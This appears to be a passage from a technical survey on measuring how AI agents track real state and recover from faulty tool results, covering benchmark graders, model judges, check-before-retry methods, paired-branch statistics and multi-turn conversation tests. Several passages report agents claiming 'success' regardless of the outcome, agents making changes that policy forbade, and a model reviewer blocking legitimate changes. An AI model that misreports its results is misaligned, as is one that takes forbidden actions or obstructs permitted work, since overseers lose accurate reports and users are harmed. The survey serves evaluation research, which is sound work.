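The subset of checks depends on the domain and the release. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), airline tasks use the database and the required information, while phone-company tasks use assertions about the environment, sometimes with required actions. Since the March 2026 release, 112 of the 114 shop tasks have combined the database check with statements that a language model judges, although only 40 of them contain any statements. The newest version, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, adds a banking domain that also scores changes to the database, such as whether the agent froze a card or opened a dispute. It also corrects wrong expected actions in the older tasks, which could have caused an agent that did the right thing to fail.

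A database comparison can also fail without any visible error. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined a public leaderboard that used τ-bench's airline tasks. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, but one general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and stopped without formally ending the conversation. So only about half of its runs were graded, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the missing runs, the agent's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed its 13-point gap with an agent built for the benchmark.

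Most of that gain came from tasks that only require reading the database. An agent passes these if it leaves the database unchanged, even if it does nothing. This matters for recovery tests, where stopping is sometimes the right answer. Testers should report how many runs the grader scored and also run an agent that does nothing, to see how many tasks it passes.

Even a correct comparison with the final state does not show how the agent reached it. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) had agents file an issue and write a report in GitLab, a system for managing software projects. Gupta scored the final state separately from the full requirements, which included reading the source files and verifying the result. Of 1,879 runs, 318 reached the correct state but failed the full requirements, and in 311 of those the agent had skipped required reading. This did no harm here because the prompt supplied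 the exact text to write. In a task where the files might have changed, an agent that skipped the reading could lose track of the real state.

### Comparing the state before and after

Agents can complete the task and damage something else on the way. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, check for this in replicas of four workplace services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. They save every table before and after the run and compute three sets:

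- **Added:** records that exist only afterwards.
- **Deleted:** records that existed only before.
- **Modified:** records with the same identifier but different contents.

Each task comes with assertions about the changes it requires and a list of fields to ignore, such as timestamps. Any other change fails the task. The partial score for a task is

s = clean · (number of assertions satisfied)

where clean is 1 if there were no unexplained changes and 0 otherwise. An agent that makes nine of ten required changes and deletes an unrelated file scores zero. For the booking agent, the only permitted change would be the date on one reservation, so a second reservation would fail the task.

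Across 224 tasks, nine models working without documentation for the services scored between 38% (Llama 4 Scout) and 88% (DeepSeek-V3.2) of the available points and fully completed between 29% and 76% of tasks. Pysklo and colleagues write that τ-bench does not check for unrelated changes. *SpeechGym*, however, describes τ²-bench as comparing whole databases, which would catch such changes too. Agent-Diff's method has the advantage of showing which change was wrong and letting the task's author exempt harmless ones.

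Comparing two snapshots misses any change that the agent made and then reversed. If it moved the booking to Sunday and then to Saturday, the database would look right, but the restaurant might already have texted the user a confirmation for Sunday. The method also attributes every change to the agent. Pysklo and colleagues give each run an isolated environment, which keeps out other people's changes, but a tester who deliberately resets the booking to Friday halfway through must exclude that change from the comparison.

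### Running tests on the result

When many final states would be acceptable, a tester can write programs that check particular properties of the final state. AppWorld scores tasks this way, by testing how the agent changed AppWorld's databases. Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of command-line tasks, copies the files the agent left behind into a separate container and runs the tests there. This blocks many ways of cheating and lets testers regrade old runs when the tests improve. Some recovery tests instead replay the agent's later actions, a method described below.

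A test suite misses any error its writer did not think to check for, whereas a state comparison rejects every change that nobody has approved. A booking test that only checks whether a Saturday reservation exists would pass the run with two tables. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* gives a similar example, in which an interrupted write can leave an invoice's row without its amount. A test that only checks for the row would pass, so the test must also compare the invoice number and amount with the values requested.

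### Asking the agent what it believes

None of the checks above would catch the booking agent that reached the right state while believing the move had failed. To catch that mistaken belief, the tester can ask the agent what day the reservation is for and how it knows, then compare the answer with the database. Pakhomov and colleagues used a simple version of this in their experiments by instructing agents to state their belief in one or two sentences before each action.

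The question can change the belief it is meant to measure. It may prompt the agent to look up the booking, or put a lost instruction back into the record, as Yue's question to OpenClaw did. To avoid this, the tester can use a frozen state to make a copy of the agent, switch off the copy's tools, and question it while the original continues without being asked.

The answer may also be weak evidence of what the agent believes. Two of the four agent designs in Advani's AppWorld data always wrote "success" when they finished, whatever had happened. An agent's actions can be better evidence. In the false-receipt experiment (covered in a later section), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote an exact duplicate of a record in 51% of runs where a receipt wrongly reported failure, compared with 4% where the receipt correctly reported success. An agent that repeats a completed action probably believes the action failed,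 or at least doubts that it worked.

### Having a model judge the transcript

Companies that deploy agents usually have no reference database for each request, so they often have a language model read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared such judges with other checks on 2,160 τ²-bench runs by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict twice on 98% of runs but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark scored as failures.

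Im and a second annotator labelled 120 runs by hand to find out which verdicts were right. In 11 of them, the agent had made a change that the company's policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that did not qualify. Im also tried a very simple check based only on whether the task called for a database change and whether one occurred.

| Check | Agreement with humans on task success (%) | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
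|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, given the policy | 61.5 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, given the policy | 61.5 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7 | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the policy | 58.0 | 0 | 40 |
| Simple write check | 76.6 | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 81.8 | 0 | 9 |

Passing every run would have given 56.8% agreement, and the weaker judges barely improved on that. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better, but giving it the policy made it mark most of the correct runs as failures. The write check can't verify that the agent wrote the right thing, so it would pass a booking wrongly moved to Sunday.

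Advani's results suggest that judges are so lenient because they tend to be misled by confident closing messages. AUROC here is the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, where 0.5 is chance. None of five judges scored above 0.65 on τ²-bench, even with the full task specification. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 0.83 on unseen tasks. If people reviewed the 10% of runs it ranked most suspicious, they would catch 72% of false successes, against 13% with the best judge, though half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. Advani's judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Im's figures are the better guide to current ones.

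Judges are even worse at finding where a run went wrong. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could identify the step responsible for a false result. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 41% of the time. The five proprietary models averaged 12% on errors in tool use. These figures understate performance on ordinary transcripts, because the benchmark excludes any case on which four judging models fully agreed.

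The transcript may also be wrong. In the leaderboard that Liu audited, the grader replayed the reference actions in the agent's own environment, which added them to the record of the agent's actions. This affected 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, yet its record showed the complete correct sequence.

A model judge is more useful when it has a narrower job. Smyth and colleagues used software to work out which files each agent had read. They then gave that list and the agent's report to a model, which only had to classify what the report claimed. For the booking agent, software would read the date from the database and a model would read it from the message.

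### Checking an action before retrying it

An agent can also check the real state during the run, when there is still time to avoid damage. This matters most after a timeout, which can also leave an action half done. The method in *Verified Tool Calls* works as follows:

1. Send the request with a unique key, so that a server that supports such keys can recognise a repeat and ignore it.
2. If the response is a clear success or failure, accept it.
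3. If the response is ambiguous, wait, then check whether the intended effect is present.
4. If the effect is present, report success. If the check is inconclusive, wait and check again. If the effect is absent, send the request again with the same key.

The experiment used a small Gemini model and two simulated tasks. One was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the low fault level, 5% of calls timed out after the request had gone out, and at the high level 35% did. Other faults included partial writes and delayed updates. Each cell in the table shows a percentage of 25 runs.

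| Task | Fault level | Success, plain retry | Success, check first | Duplicates, plain retry | Duplicates, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 92 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Customer | Medium | 84 | 100 | 44 | 16 |
| Customer | High | 64 | 100 | 72 | 20 |
| Invoice | Low | 100 | 100 | 32 | 0 |
| Invoice | Medium | 96 | 96 | 52 | 16 |
| Invoice | High | 96 | 100 | 76 | 20 |

Four of the six reductions in duplicates were statistically significant, as was one of the gains in success. The comparison favors the method, because the plain-retry agent was prompted to retry without checking and to leave out the keys. An agent without those instructions might have checked. A tester should also count duplicates separately, because a successful run can still contain one. In the invoice results, with plain retries at the high fault level, 96% of runs succeeded but 76% contained a duplicate.

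Most of the benefit seems to come from checking rather than retrying. In a separate run of the customer task, retrying without checking succeeded about 58% of the time and left duplicates in 42% of runs. Checking first and retrying only if necessary succeeded 72% of the time and left duplicates in 28% of runs. Checking and never retrying had 80% success and 20% duplicates, though the difference between the two checking methods may be due to chance. Pysklo and colleagues found a similar pattern in Agent-Diff, where looking up the correct value predicted higher scores and repeating the same call predicted failure for eight of the nine models. This correlation may not be causal, since agents may repeat calls more on tasks they can't solve.

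The method requires someone to write a check for every kind of action, and outdated data can still make its result wrong. The waiting and the extra queries also take time, which the paper does not measure. Half-finished actions are still hard to handle even with a good check, because a server that recognises the key may ignore the second request and leave the missing half undone.

A check must also look at the real state, not just the record. Im tested a safeguard in which a model reviewed each proposed database change against a shortened copy of the conversation. The safeguard did not significantly reduce forbidden changes, and it sometimes blocked legitimate ones. In one run, the reviewer rejected a valid change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The status was at character 950 of a tool result, but the shortened copy kept only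 the first 800 characters.

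## How to tell whether a recovery step helped or harmed

Like Im's safeguard, a recovery step can spoil a run that was about to succeed. For example, the booking agent might trust an outdated lookup and book a second table.

Success rates after a recovery step hide such cases and include successes the step did not cause. In one set of 93 runs in the household simulator ALFWorld, 74 succeeded after the agent refreshed its view of the environment, but 59 of those would have succeeded anyway. The refresh turned 15 failures into successes and 4 successes into failures, raising the success rate from 68% to 80%. The success rate after a step can also make a useful step look bad. If agents mostly use the step when a run is going poorly, few of those runs will succeed, even if it helps.

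### Branching one run into two

These counts come from *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, where the tester continues each run twice from the same frozen state, once with a refresh and once without. Both branches have the same history, environment, model and settings.

For task i, let Y_i⁰ be 1 if the branch without the recovery step succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let Y_iᵐ be the same for the branch with recovery step m. Then:

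- **Rescue:** R_i = 1 if Y_i⁰ = 0 and Y_iᵐ = 1, and otherwise 0. The step turns a failure into a success.
- **Harm:** H_i = 1 if Y_i⁰ = 1 and Y_iᵐ = 0, and otherwise 0. The step turns a success into a failure.
- **Effect on the task:** τ_i = Y_iᵐ − Y_i⁰ = R_i − H_i.

The net effect over N tasks is the number of rescues minus the number of harms, divided by N. A net gain of 5 percentage points over 100 tasks could mean 5 rescues and no harms, or 30 rescues and 25 harms. In the second case, the developer has much more to gain from learning when to use the step.

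Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, turn the same counts into a rule for deciding whether to use a recovery step at all. If p is the failure rate without the step, r the share of failures it rescues and d the share of successes it harms, then

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

which is positive when p > d / (r + d). In the 93 ALFWorld runs, p was 32%, r was 50% and d was 6%. The step would have helped at any failure rate above about 11%.

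Vasudev and colleagues tested a small model that watched an agent and predicted failure. When it raised an alarm, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The model rated a failing case as riskier than a successful one 94% of the time. Yet on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, the interventions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%. On ALFWorld, where Qwen-3-8B failed 94% of the time, the best version raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points.

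They recommend estimating p, r and d in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. They correctly predicted a gain with their ALFWorld pilot, but the agent succeeded on only about five of the 50 tasks in a typical run, so the estimate of d was very rough. They also compared separate full runs instead of branching from a shared state, so some of the rescues and harms they counted were probably due to ordinary variation between runs.

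### The ALFWorld refresh experiment

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* tested an agent in ALFWorld, where agents carry out household tasks by typing commands and reading descriptions of what they see. The agent used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and always chose the most likely next token. A quarter of the way through each task, the harness replaced the current observation with the one from two actions earlier, without changing the environment itself. To refresh the observation, the harness issued an extra "look" command and added the result to the record. For comparison, the experiment also tested refreshes when the observation was correct.

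| Observation (106 tasks) | Rescues | Harms | Net effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 6 | −3.77 | −9.43 to 0.94 |
| Two steps out of date | 17 | 10 | +6.60 | −2.83 to 16.04 |

The net effect of refreshing is (2 − 6)/106 for healthy runs and (17 − 10)/106 for runs with an outdated observation. Taken at face value, refreshing every run would help overall only if more than 36% of runs had an outdated observation. Below that share, the harm to healthy runs would outweigh the gain.

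Looking around can ruin a run that was going well, possibly because the agent takes the interruption as a sign that it has made a mistake. Vasudev and colleagues describe an agent that immediately gave the right answer to a question about a Cantonese slang term. After three interventions, it had second-guessed itself and answered in Chinese characters instead of the English spelling the question asked for.

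Both intervals in the table include zero. The difference between the two effects is 10.38 points, with an interval from 0.00 to 20.75. On a second set of 100 tasks, the net effect was zero with correct observations and +4.00 points with outdated ones. The interval for that difference ran from −5 to 14. The difference is in the same direction in both sets, but the second result is weaker.

### Is 17 against 10 convincing?

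The standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes is McNemar's test, which ignores pairs where both branches ended the same way. With outdated observations, that leaves 27 of the 106 pairs. If refreshing had no net effect, each of the 27 would be as likely to be a rescue as a harm, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10, in either direction, is

p = 2 · Σ C(27, k) / 2²⁷, summed over k from 0 to 10, ≈ 0.25

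A refresh with no net effect would therefore produce a result at least this lopsided about one time in four. For the 2 rescues and 6 harms with correct observations, p is about 0.29.

This exact version of the test is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, checked it in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, its false positive rate never exceeded 3.7%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed from the p-value. This lowers p to about 0.18, which is still weak evidence.

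The 15 rescues and 4 harms among the 93 runs look stronger, with an exact p of about 0.02. But these runs used only one of the four delays that the experiment tested between the error and the refresh, and multiplying p by four to correct for the multiple tests gives about 0.08. The 93 tasks also exclude those the agent failed even without an injected error, so they overrepresent tasks it could complete.

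To estimate how many pairs would settle the matter, a tester can use the formula in Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*:

N = (z₁ + z₂)² · σ² / δ²

Here δ is the net effect and σ² is the variance of the paired differences. The value of z₁ sets the significance level and z₂ the probability of detecting a real effect. In the ALFWorld results, δ = 7/106 = 0.066 and σ² = 27/106 − δ² = 0.250. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, z₁ + z₂ = 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, so

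N = 2.80² · 0.250 / 0.066² ≈ 450 pairs

A 90% chance of detecting the effect would require about 600 pairs. If the true effect is 4 points, as in the second set of tasks, and outcomes differ in the same share of pairs, an 80% chance would require about 1,240 pairs. A study with 225 pairs would reach significance if it found the same proportions of rescues and harms, but by chance about half of studies that size would not reach it.

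These figures are estimates for planning, since the observed effect is uncertain. They would probably be larger without pairing. Across 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that using a formula for unpaired data typically multiplied the number of questions required by 2.15.

### Luck within a pair

Running each branch once gives only one outcome per choice, and either outcome could be a fluke. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The same agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Success rates varied even when the model was set to choose the most likely token every time, because the software and hardware that run a model introduce small differences. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text and then took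 different approaches.

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success whether or not it refreshes, and we run it once with the refresh and once without. The chance that only the refreshed run succeeds, which would be counted as a rescue, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%. The chance that only the other run succeeds, which would be counted as a harm, is also 24%. Over many tasks the net effect averages zero, but counting rescues and harms separately makes the refresh look as if it often helps and often hurts. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* reduces this problem by using the same settings for both branches and checking that their histories match exactly. However, the refresh adds text to one branch, and even irrelevant text could change what the agent does next.

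The obvious solution is to run each branch several times. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated robot arms, running each choice 4 times from each saved state, and 16 times where the result was close. In 14 of 66 failed runs, it found at least one saved state from which simply carrying on would have succeeded at least half the time. When a scripted recovery movement was also allowed, the number rose to 34. In the 14 runs, comparing just one branch with the recovery movement and one without might have made the movement seem responsible for a success that was likely anyway.

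Running each branch once may be enough when the recovery step has a large effect. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) repeated their branches five times from 72 ALFWorld states, and the best choice changed in only 4.2% of them. But their recovery step handed the task to an expert that could often finish it. A refresh has a smaller effect, so chance could more easily reverse the result.

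Running each branch several times also makes better use of a limited supply of tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that a model's randomness typically adds more uncertainty than the choice of questions. If that holds for recovery tests, repeated runs could replace some of the 450 tasks.

### Why refreshing works

A refresh might help because the agent reads the current state, or because the extra step interrupts a run that was going wrong. To separate these explanations, *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* added a refresh that queried the environment but hid the answer from the agent. It also tested replanning, which involves no new query. The table gives net effects in points on 67 tasks.

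| Recovery step | Correct observation, immediate step | Outdated observation, step after four more actions |
|---|---|---|
| Full refresh | −8.96 | +13.43 |
| Refresh with the answer hidden | −5.97 | +10.45 |
| Replanning | −14.93 | +1.49 |

With outdated observations, the full refresh rescued ten tasks and harmed one. The hidden refresh rescued nine and harmed two. The full refresh also rescued eight of those nine tasks. In those eight cases, the agent did not need to see the refreshed observation.

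The timing may explain this. The harness falsified only one observation, and by the time of the refresh the agent had seen the real results of four more actions. The record probably already contained enough to correct the mistake, and the extra step may have prompted the agent to stop repeating a failing approach. But interruption can't be the whole explanation, because replanning also interrupts the agent and hardly helped. The experiment doesn't show what the extra query did that replanning did not.

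It also doesn't show that the content is useless. In a direct comparison, the full refresh had the better outcome on four tasks and the hidden refresh on two, and these are far too few tasks to detect a modest difference. The content should matter more when the agent has no other evidence, as when the booking agent has only a false receipt to go on. Testers should still include a hidden refresh, because it works like a placebo in a drug trial.

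### Learning when to refresh

If refreshing helps some runs and harms others, the harness needs a way to choose between them. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* uses its paired runs to train a rule that it calls the Causal Intervention Router. Three simple statistical models look at signs such as repeated actions, lack of progress, and actions that don't fit the observations. They estimate:

- p_err, the probability that the agent has received a faulty observation;
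- p₀, the probability of success without a refresh;
- p₁, the probability of success with an immediate refresh.

The rule then calculates a score:

u = (1 − p₀)·p₁ − λ·p₀·(1 − p₁)

The first term is high when the agent is likely to fail without a refresh and succeed with one. The second term is high in the opposite case, and λ = 2 doubles its weight. The score is therefore positive only if a refresh more than doubles the odds of success. For example, if the agent has a 1 in 2 chance of success without a refresh, its chance with one must be greater than 2 in 3.

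The rule checks the run one, two and four actions after the point where an error may have occurred. It refreshes at most once per run, the first time that p_err is at least 87.6%, the predicted chance of failure is at least 5.2% and u is not negative. The developers chose these thresholds using the training tasks, allowing the rule to harm no more than 2% of runs with correct observations.

They then tested it on 75 new tasks, each under four conditions, for a total of 300 runs.

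| Observation | Success without refreshing (%) | Success with the rule (%) | Rescues | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81.33 | 81.33 | 0 | 0 |
| One step out of date | 68.00 | 69.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Two steps out of date | 60.00 | 69.33 | 9 | 2 |
| Missing | 72.00 | 73.33 | 1 | 0 |
| All runs | 70.33 | 73.33 | 11 | 2 |

The overall gain was 3.00 points, with an interval from 0.67 to 5.67. The rule triggered a refresh in 49 runs, and in 36 of them the refresh did not change the outcome.

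A plain anomaly detector that used the same estimate of p_err, but didn't predict whether a refresh would help, did nearly as well. It gained 1.67 points, with 6 rescues and 1 harm. When adjusted to refresh about as often as the learned rule, it gained 2.00 points, with 6 rescues and no harms. The learned rule gained 1.00 point more than this adjusted version, but the interval, −0.67 to 2.67, includes zero. The experiment therefore supports selective refreshing over never refreshing, but it doesn't establish that predicting the benefit of a refresh works better than detecting the error.

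Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence for predicting the benefit. From each saved ALFWorld state, they compared letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. They then trained two controllers, identical except that one learned to predict failure and the other learned to predict the value of a handover. Regret, the gap between the chosen branch and the best branch they had run, fell from 0.51 with failure prediction to 0.09 with value prediction. Among states with a high predicted risk of failure, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, so the predicted risk alone was not enough to choose between them.

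Another test used live handovers to GPT-5.4 on 300 new tasks. A controller that had learned from the outcomes of handovers handed over in 35% of runs and succeeded in 45% of runs. One that relied on predicted failure handed over in 48% and succeeded in 37%. However, handing over to a stronger model is very different from a refresh. The gains were also small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help available was having the same model check its work.

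The learned refresh rule would probably help less in ordinary use, because three-quarters of its test runs contained an injected error. If only one run in twenty had an observation two steps out of date and the rest were correct, the same results would imply a gain of less than half a point. False alarms would also matter more. The rule did not intervene in any of the 75 runs with correct observations, but that is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%. The results also may not carry over to stronger models or to agents that work with databases and files, since the experiment used one 14-billion-parameter model in one household simulator.

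### Expected recovery regret

The paired design compares a recovery step with carrying on. Expected recovery regret, which Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, propose, instead compares an agent with the best possible one:

ERR(π) = E[L(π, F) − L(π\*, F)]

Here π is the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, and F is the random process that produces tool errors. L is the total loss over a run, which counts unresolved tool failures and adds a smaller penalty for the text the model processes. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The policy π\* has the lowest expected loss under F. An agent with zero regret recovers as well as possible, though it may still fail often if the tools are unreliable enough.

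To calculate this directly, a tester would need to know both π\* and F, and for real agents nobody does. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu therefore estimate it from an efficiency score:

ES = RR / (1 + 0.5·C)

ERR ≈ (1 − ES) / (1 − 0.9) = 10 · (1 − ES)

RR is the share of runs that succeed, and C is their cost on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time at a cost of 0.2 has an efficiency score of 0.73 and a predicted regret of about 2.7.

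They tested the formula with four open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on four tool-use benchmarks, with 200 runs for each combination of model, benchmark and recovery method. The predictions came within 5% of the reported regret. For a model with no recovery method, the formula predicted 6.88 and the reported value was 7.17. For their own method, FORTIFY, it predicted 1.86 and the reported value was 1.87.

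This close match is hard to interpret. Because π\* is unknown, Vuddanti and Chittiprolu replaced it with whichever tested method had the lowest loss. The best method should then have zero regret, but FORTIFY has the lowest regret of the five methods they list, at 1.87. They do not explain the discrepancy. They acknowledge that measuring every method against the same reference may account for part of the fit. They also expect the formula to fail when tools change their behaviour over time or when agents can retry almost for free.

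Branched runs allow a simpler calculation, because the tester can compare each choice with the better of the two branches, much as Zhang and colleagues did. In the 106 ALFWorld tasks with outdated observations, an agent that never refreshes misses 17 rescues, so its regret is 17/106, or 16 percentage points of success. An agent that always refreshes has 10 harms, so its regret is 9 points. Both figures are probably too high, because the better branch sometimes does better only by luck, which no rule could predict.

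## Tests in which the conversation unfolds or changes

An agent can lose track of a conversation even when every tool works and nobody has tampered with the record. Users leave out details, correct themselves, or mention something in passing that makes an earlier request obsolete. In these tests, the real state is what the user has said and now wants. An agent loses track of it when it acts on an older version of the request or on its own guess.

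### Requests that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks that models could mostly solve and had a simulated user reveal them bit by bit. In one maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long it will take to have 60. The problem is split into five pieces. The first is only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other four are that the fight is with Jay's sister, how many snowballs Jay can make an hour, how many are needed and how fast they melt.

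A conversation runs as follows:

1. GPT-4o mini plays the user. It sees the whole instruction but reveals only the first piece.
2. The tested model replies however it likes. Nobody has told it that more information will follow.
3. Another GPT-4o mini prompt classifies the reply, for instance as a question, a refusal or an attempted answer. A grader scores any attempted answer.
4. If the answer is wrong or missing, the user reveals at most one more piece, choosing whichever fits the conversation best.
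5. The conversation ends with a correct answer or when no pieces are left.

Each conversation is scored on its best answer. This favours the split version, because a model that gets the whole instruction at once has only one attempt. As a control, Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list. Models then achieved 95% of their score with the original wording, so the rewording explains little of any further drop in the split version.

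They tested 15 models on six tasks, with 90 to 120 instructions per task and ten runs of each version, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. The models date from early 2025 or before and are several generations old. The table shows four of the better ones, with the score for the complete instruction followed by the score for the split one.

| Task | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 |
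|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97 → 73 | 97 → 68 | 78 → 66 | 86 → 53 |
| Database queries | 93 → 46 | 97 → 44 | 94 → 35 | 92 → 35 |
| Tool calls | 95 → 63 | 98 → 36 | 95 → 33 | 90 → 60 |
| Maths problems | 92 → 71 | 90 → 64 | 85 → 70 | 82 → 63 |
| Table captions | 55 → 29 | 55 → 46 | 46 → 35 | 40 → 22 |
| Summaries of documents | 27 → 13 | 31 → 25 | 29 → 24 | 31 → 27 |

Across all models and tasks, splitting the instruction lowered scores by 39% on average. Models that reason at length before answering, such as o3, did no better than the rest.

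### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues wanted to know whether the models had become less able or less consistent. For each instruction they took the ten scores S, each between 0 and 100, and calculated:

- **Average performance:** P = the mean of S.
- **Aptitude:** A = the 90th percentile of S, which shows how well the model does in a good run.
- **Unreliability:** U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th, which shows how far a good run is from a bad one.

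When the instruction came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% but unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points on average.

That result needs careful interpretation because four of the six tasks allow only right or wrong answers. With ten runs and the usual way of calculating percentiles, an instruction that the model gets right two to eight times has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A model that goes from solving a problem in all ten runs to solving it in only three therefore loses no aptitude. The result still means that the models could usually solve the split problem in at least some runs, but it doesn't mean that they were nearly as good as before.

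Splitting an instruction into just two pieces made GPT-4o much less reliable. In the conference version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Laban and colleagues divided 31 long instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with the instruction in one piece, 49 with two and 71 with eight. Removing most of the randomness from the model's choice of words still left unreliability at around 30 points in the split conversations.

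### Do the models fail to recover?

Laban and colleagues conclude that models that take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover", but their main scores don't establish this. The scores measure whether any answer was right, and a model could notice a false assumption, apologise for it and still write a faulty query. They also combine conversations in which the model went wrong early with those in which it didn't, whereas ToolMaze's recovery rate counts only the runs in which a fault occurred.

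Their analysis of the transcripts gives some indirect support. Models tended to propose complete answers too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then to keep building on those answers after the user supplied the missing facts. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to the ones in between.

A version with one extra turn provides better evidence. After the user had revealed every piece, a final message told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, restated the whole instruction as a list and asked it to try again. The model then had the same information as in the single-message control and didn't have to detect the error itself. Scores improved but stayed below the control. The most likely reason is that the failed conversation was still in the record and continued to influence the model. This suggests that models recover only partly even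 after being told about an error, though the test doesn't measure how often they notice a mistake unprompted.

Repeating all the earlier pieces of the task at every turn improved scores by 15–20%, but they were still below the control. Warning the model that the user would probably reveal the task piece by piece improved scores by only about 1%.

Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to restart by asking the model to combine everything they have said into one instruction, then pasting it into a new conversation. The researchers did not test this directly. The single-message control is the closest thing to a test, and its 95% result suggests that restarting should work well if the combined instruction is accurate. But a model that has confused its own assumptions with the user's requirements could include those assumptions in the instruction.

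### Users who change their minds

In those conversations the user only added information. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, also had the user correct details and switch tasks. They built each conversation backwards from an existing test problem. If the original problem asks for a restaurant in Brooklyn, the user might first ask for one in New York and correct this later. To create a switch, they invented a related earlier task, such as finding a restaurant before booking it. After the last message, the request always matches the original problem, so the original grader can check the final answer.

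The main test included two changes of each kind (late details, corrections and switches) over up to seven user messages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers first when the model received the complete problem at once, then when the request changed.

| Model | Maths | Database queries | Research questions | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99 → 81 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
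| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 → 83 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 97 → 80 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97 → 76 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Grok 4.20 | 98 → 80 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97 → 79 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98 → 82 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 96 → 74 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

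The zeros for software repair probably don't mean that these agents always misunderstood the user. Tack and colleagues allowed 100 tool calls per user message, and several agents, including GPT-5.1, used all of them, mostly to search through files. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 were allowed 200 calls because they often hit the limit, so their scores in that column aren't comparable with the others. There were only 50 software problems, so each is worth two points.

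GPT-5.5's results show which changes caused the most difficulty.

| What changed, twice each | Maths | Database queries | Research questions | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| User adds a detail | 96 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| User corrects a detail | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| User switches task | 88 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All three | 81 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

When details arrived late, GPT-5.5 scored only 3 points lower on maths problems, while GPT-4.1 scored 21 points lower on problems from the same collection in the earlier study. Some of the difference is probably real progress, though Tack and colleagues spread the details over fewer messages. On research questions, late details still lowered GPT-5.5's score by 19 points. Corrections never lowered scores by much, perhaps because the simulated user announced them with phrases like "Wait, I need to correct that". Switching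 tasks was harder, since the model had to drop the old question but keep the facts that still applied.

Longer conversations alone don't explain the drop. GPT-5.1 got 87% of the maths problems right after four user messages that included three changes. It got 87.5% right when three added messages repeated earlier content, but 82% when those three messages made further changes instead.

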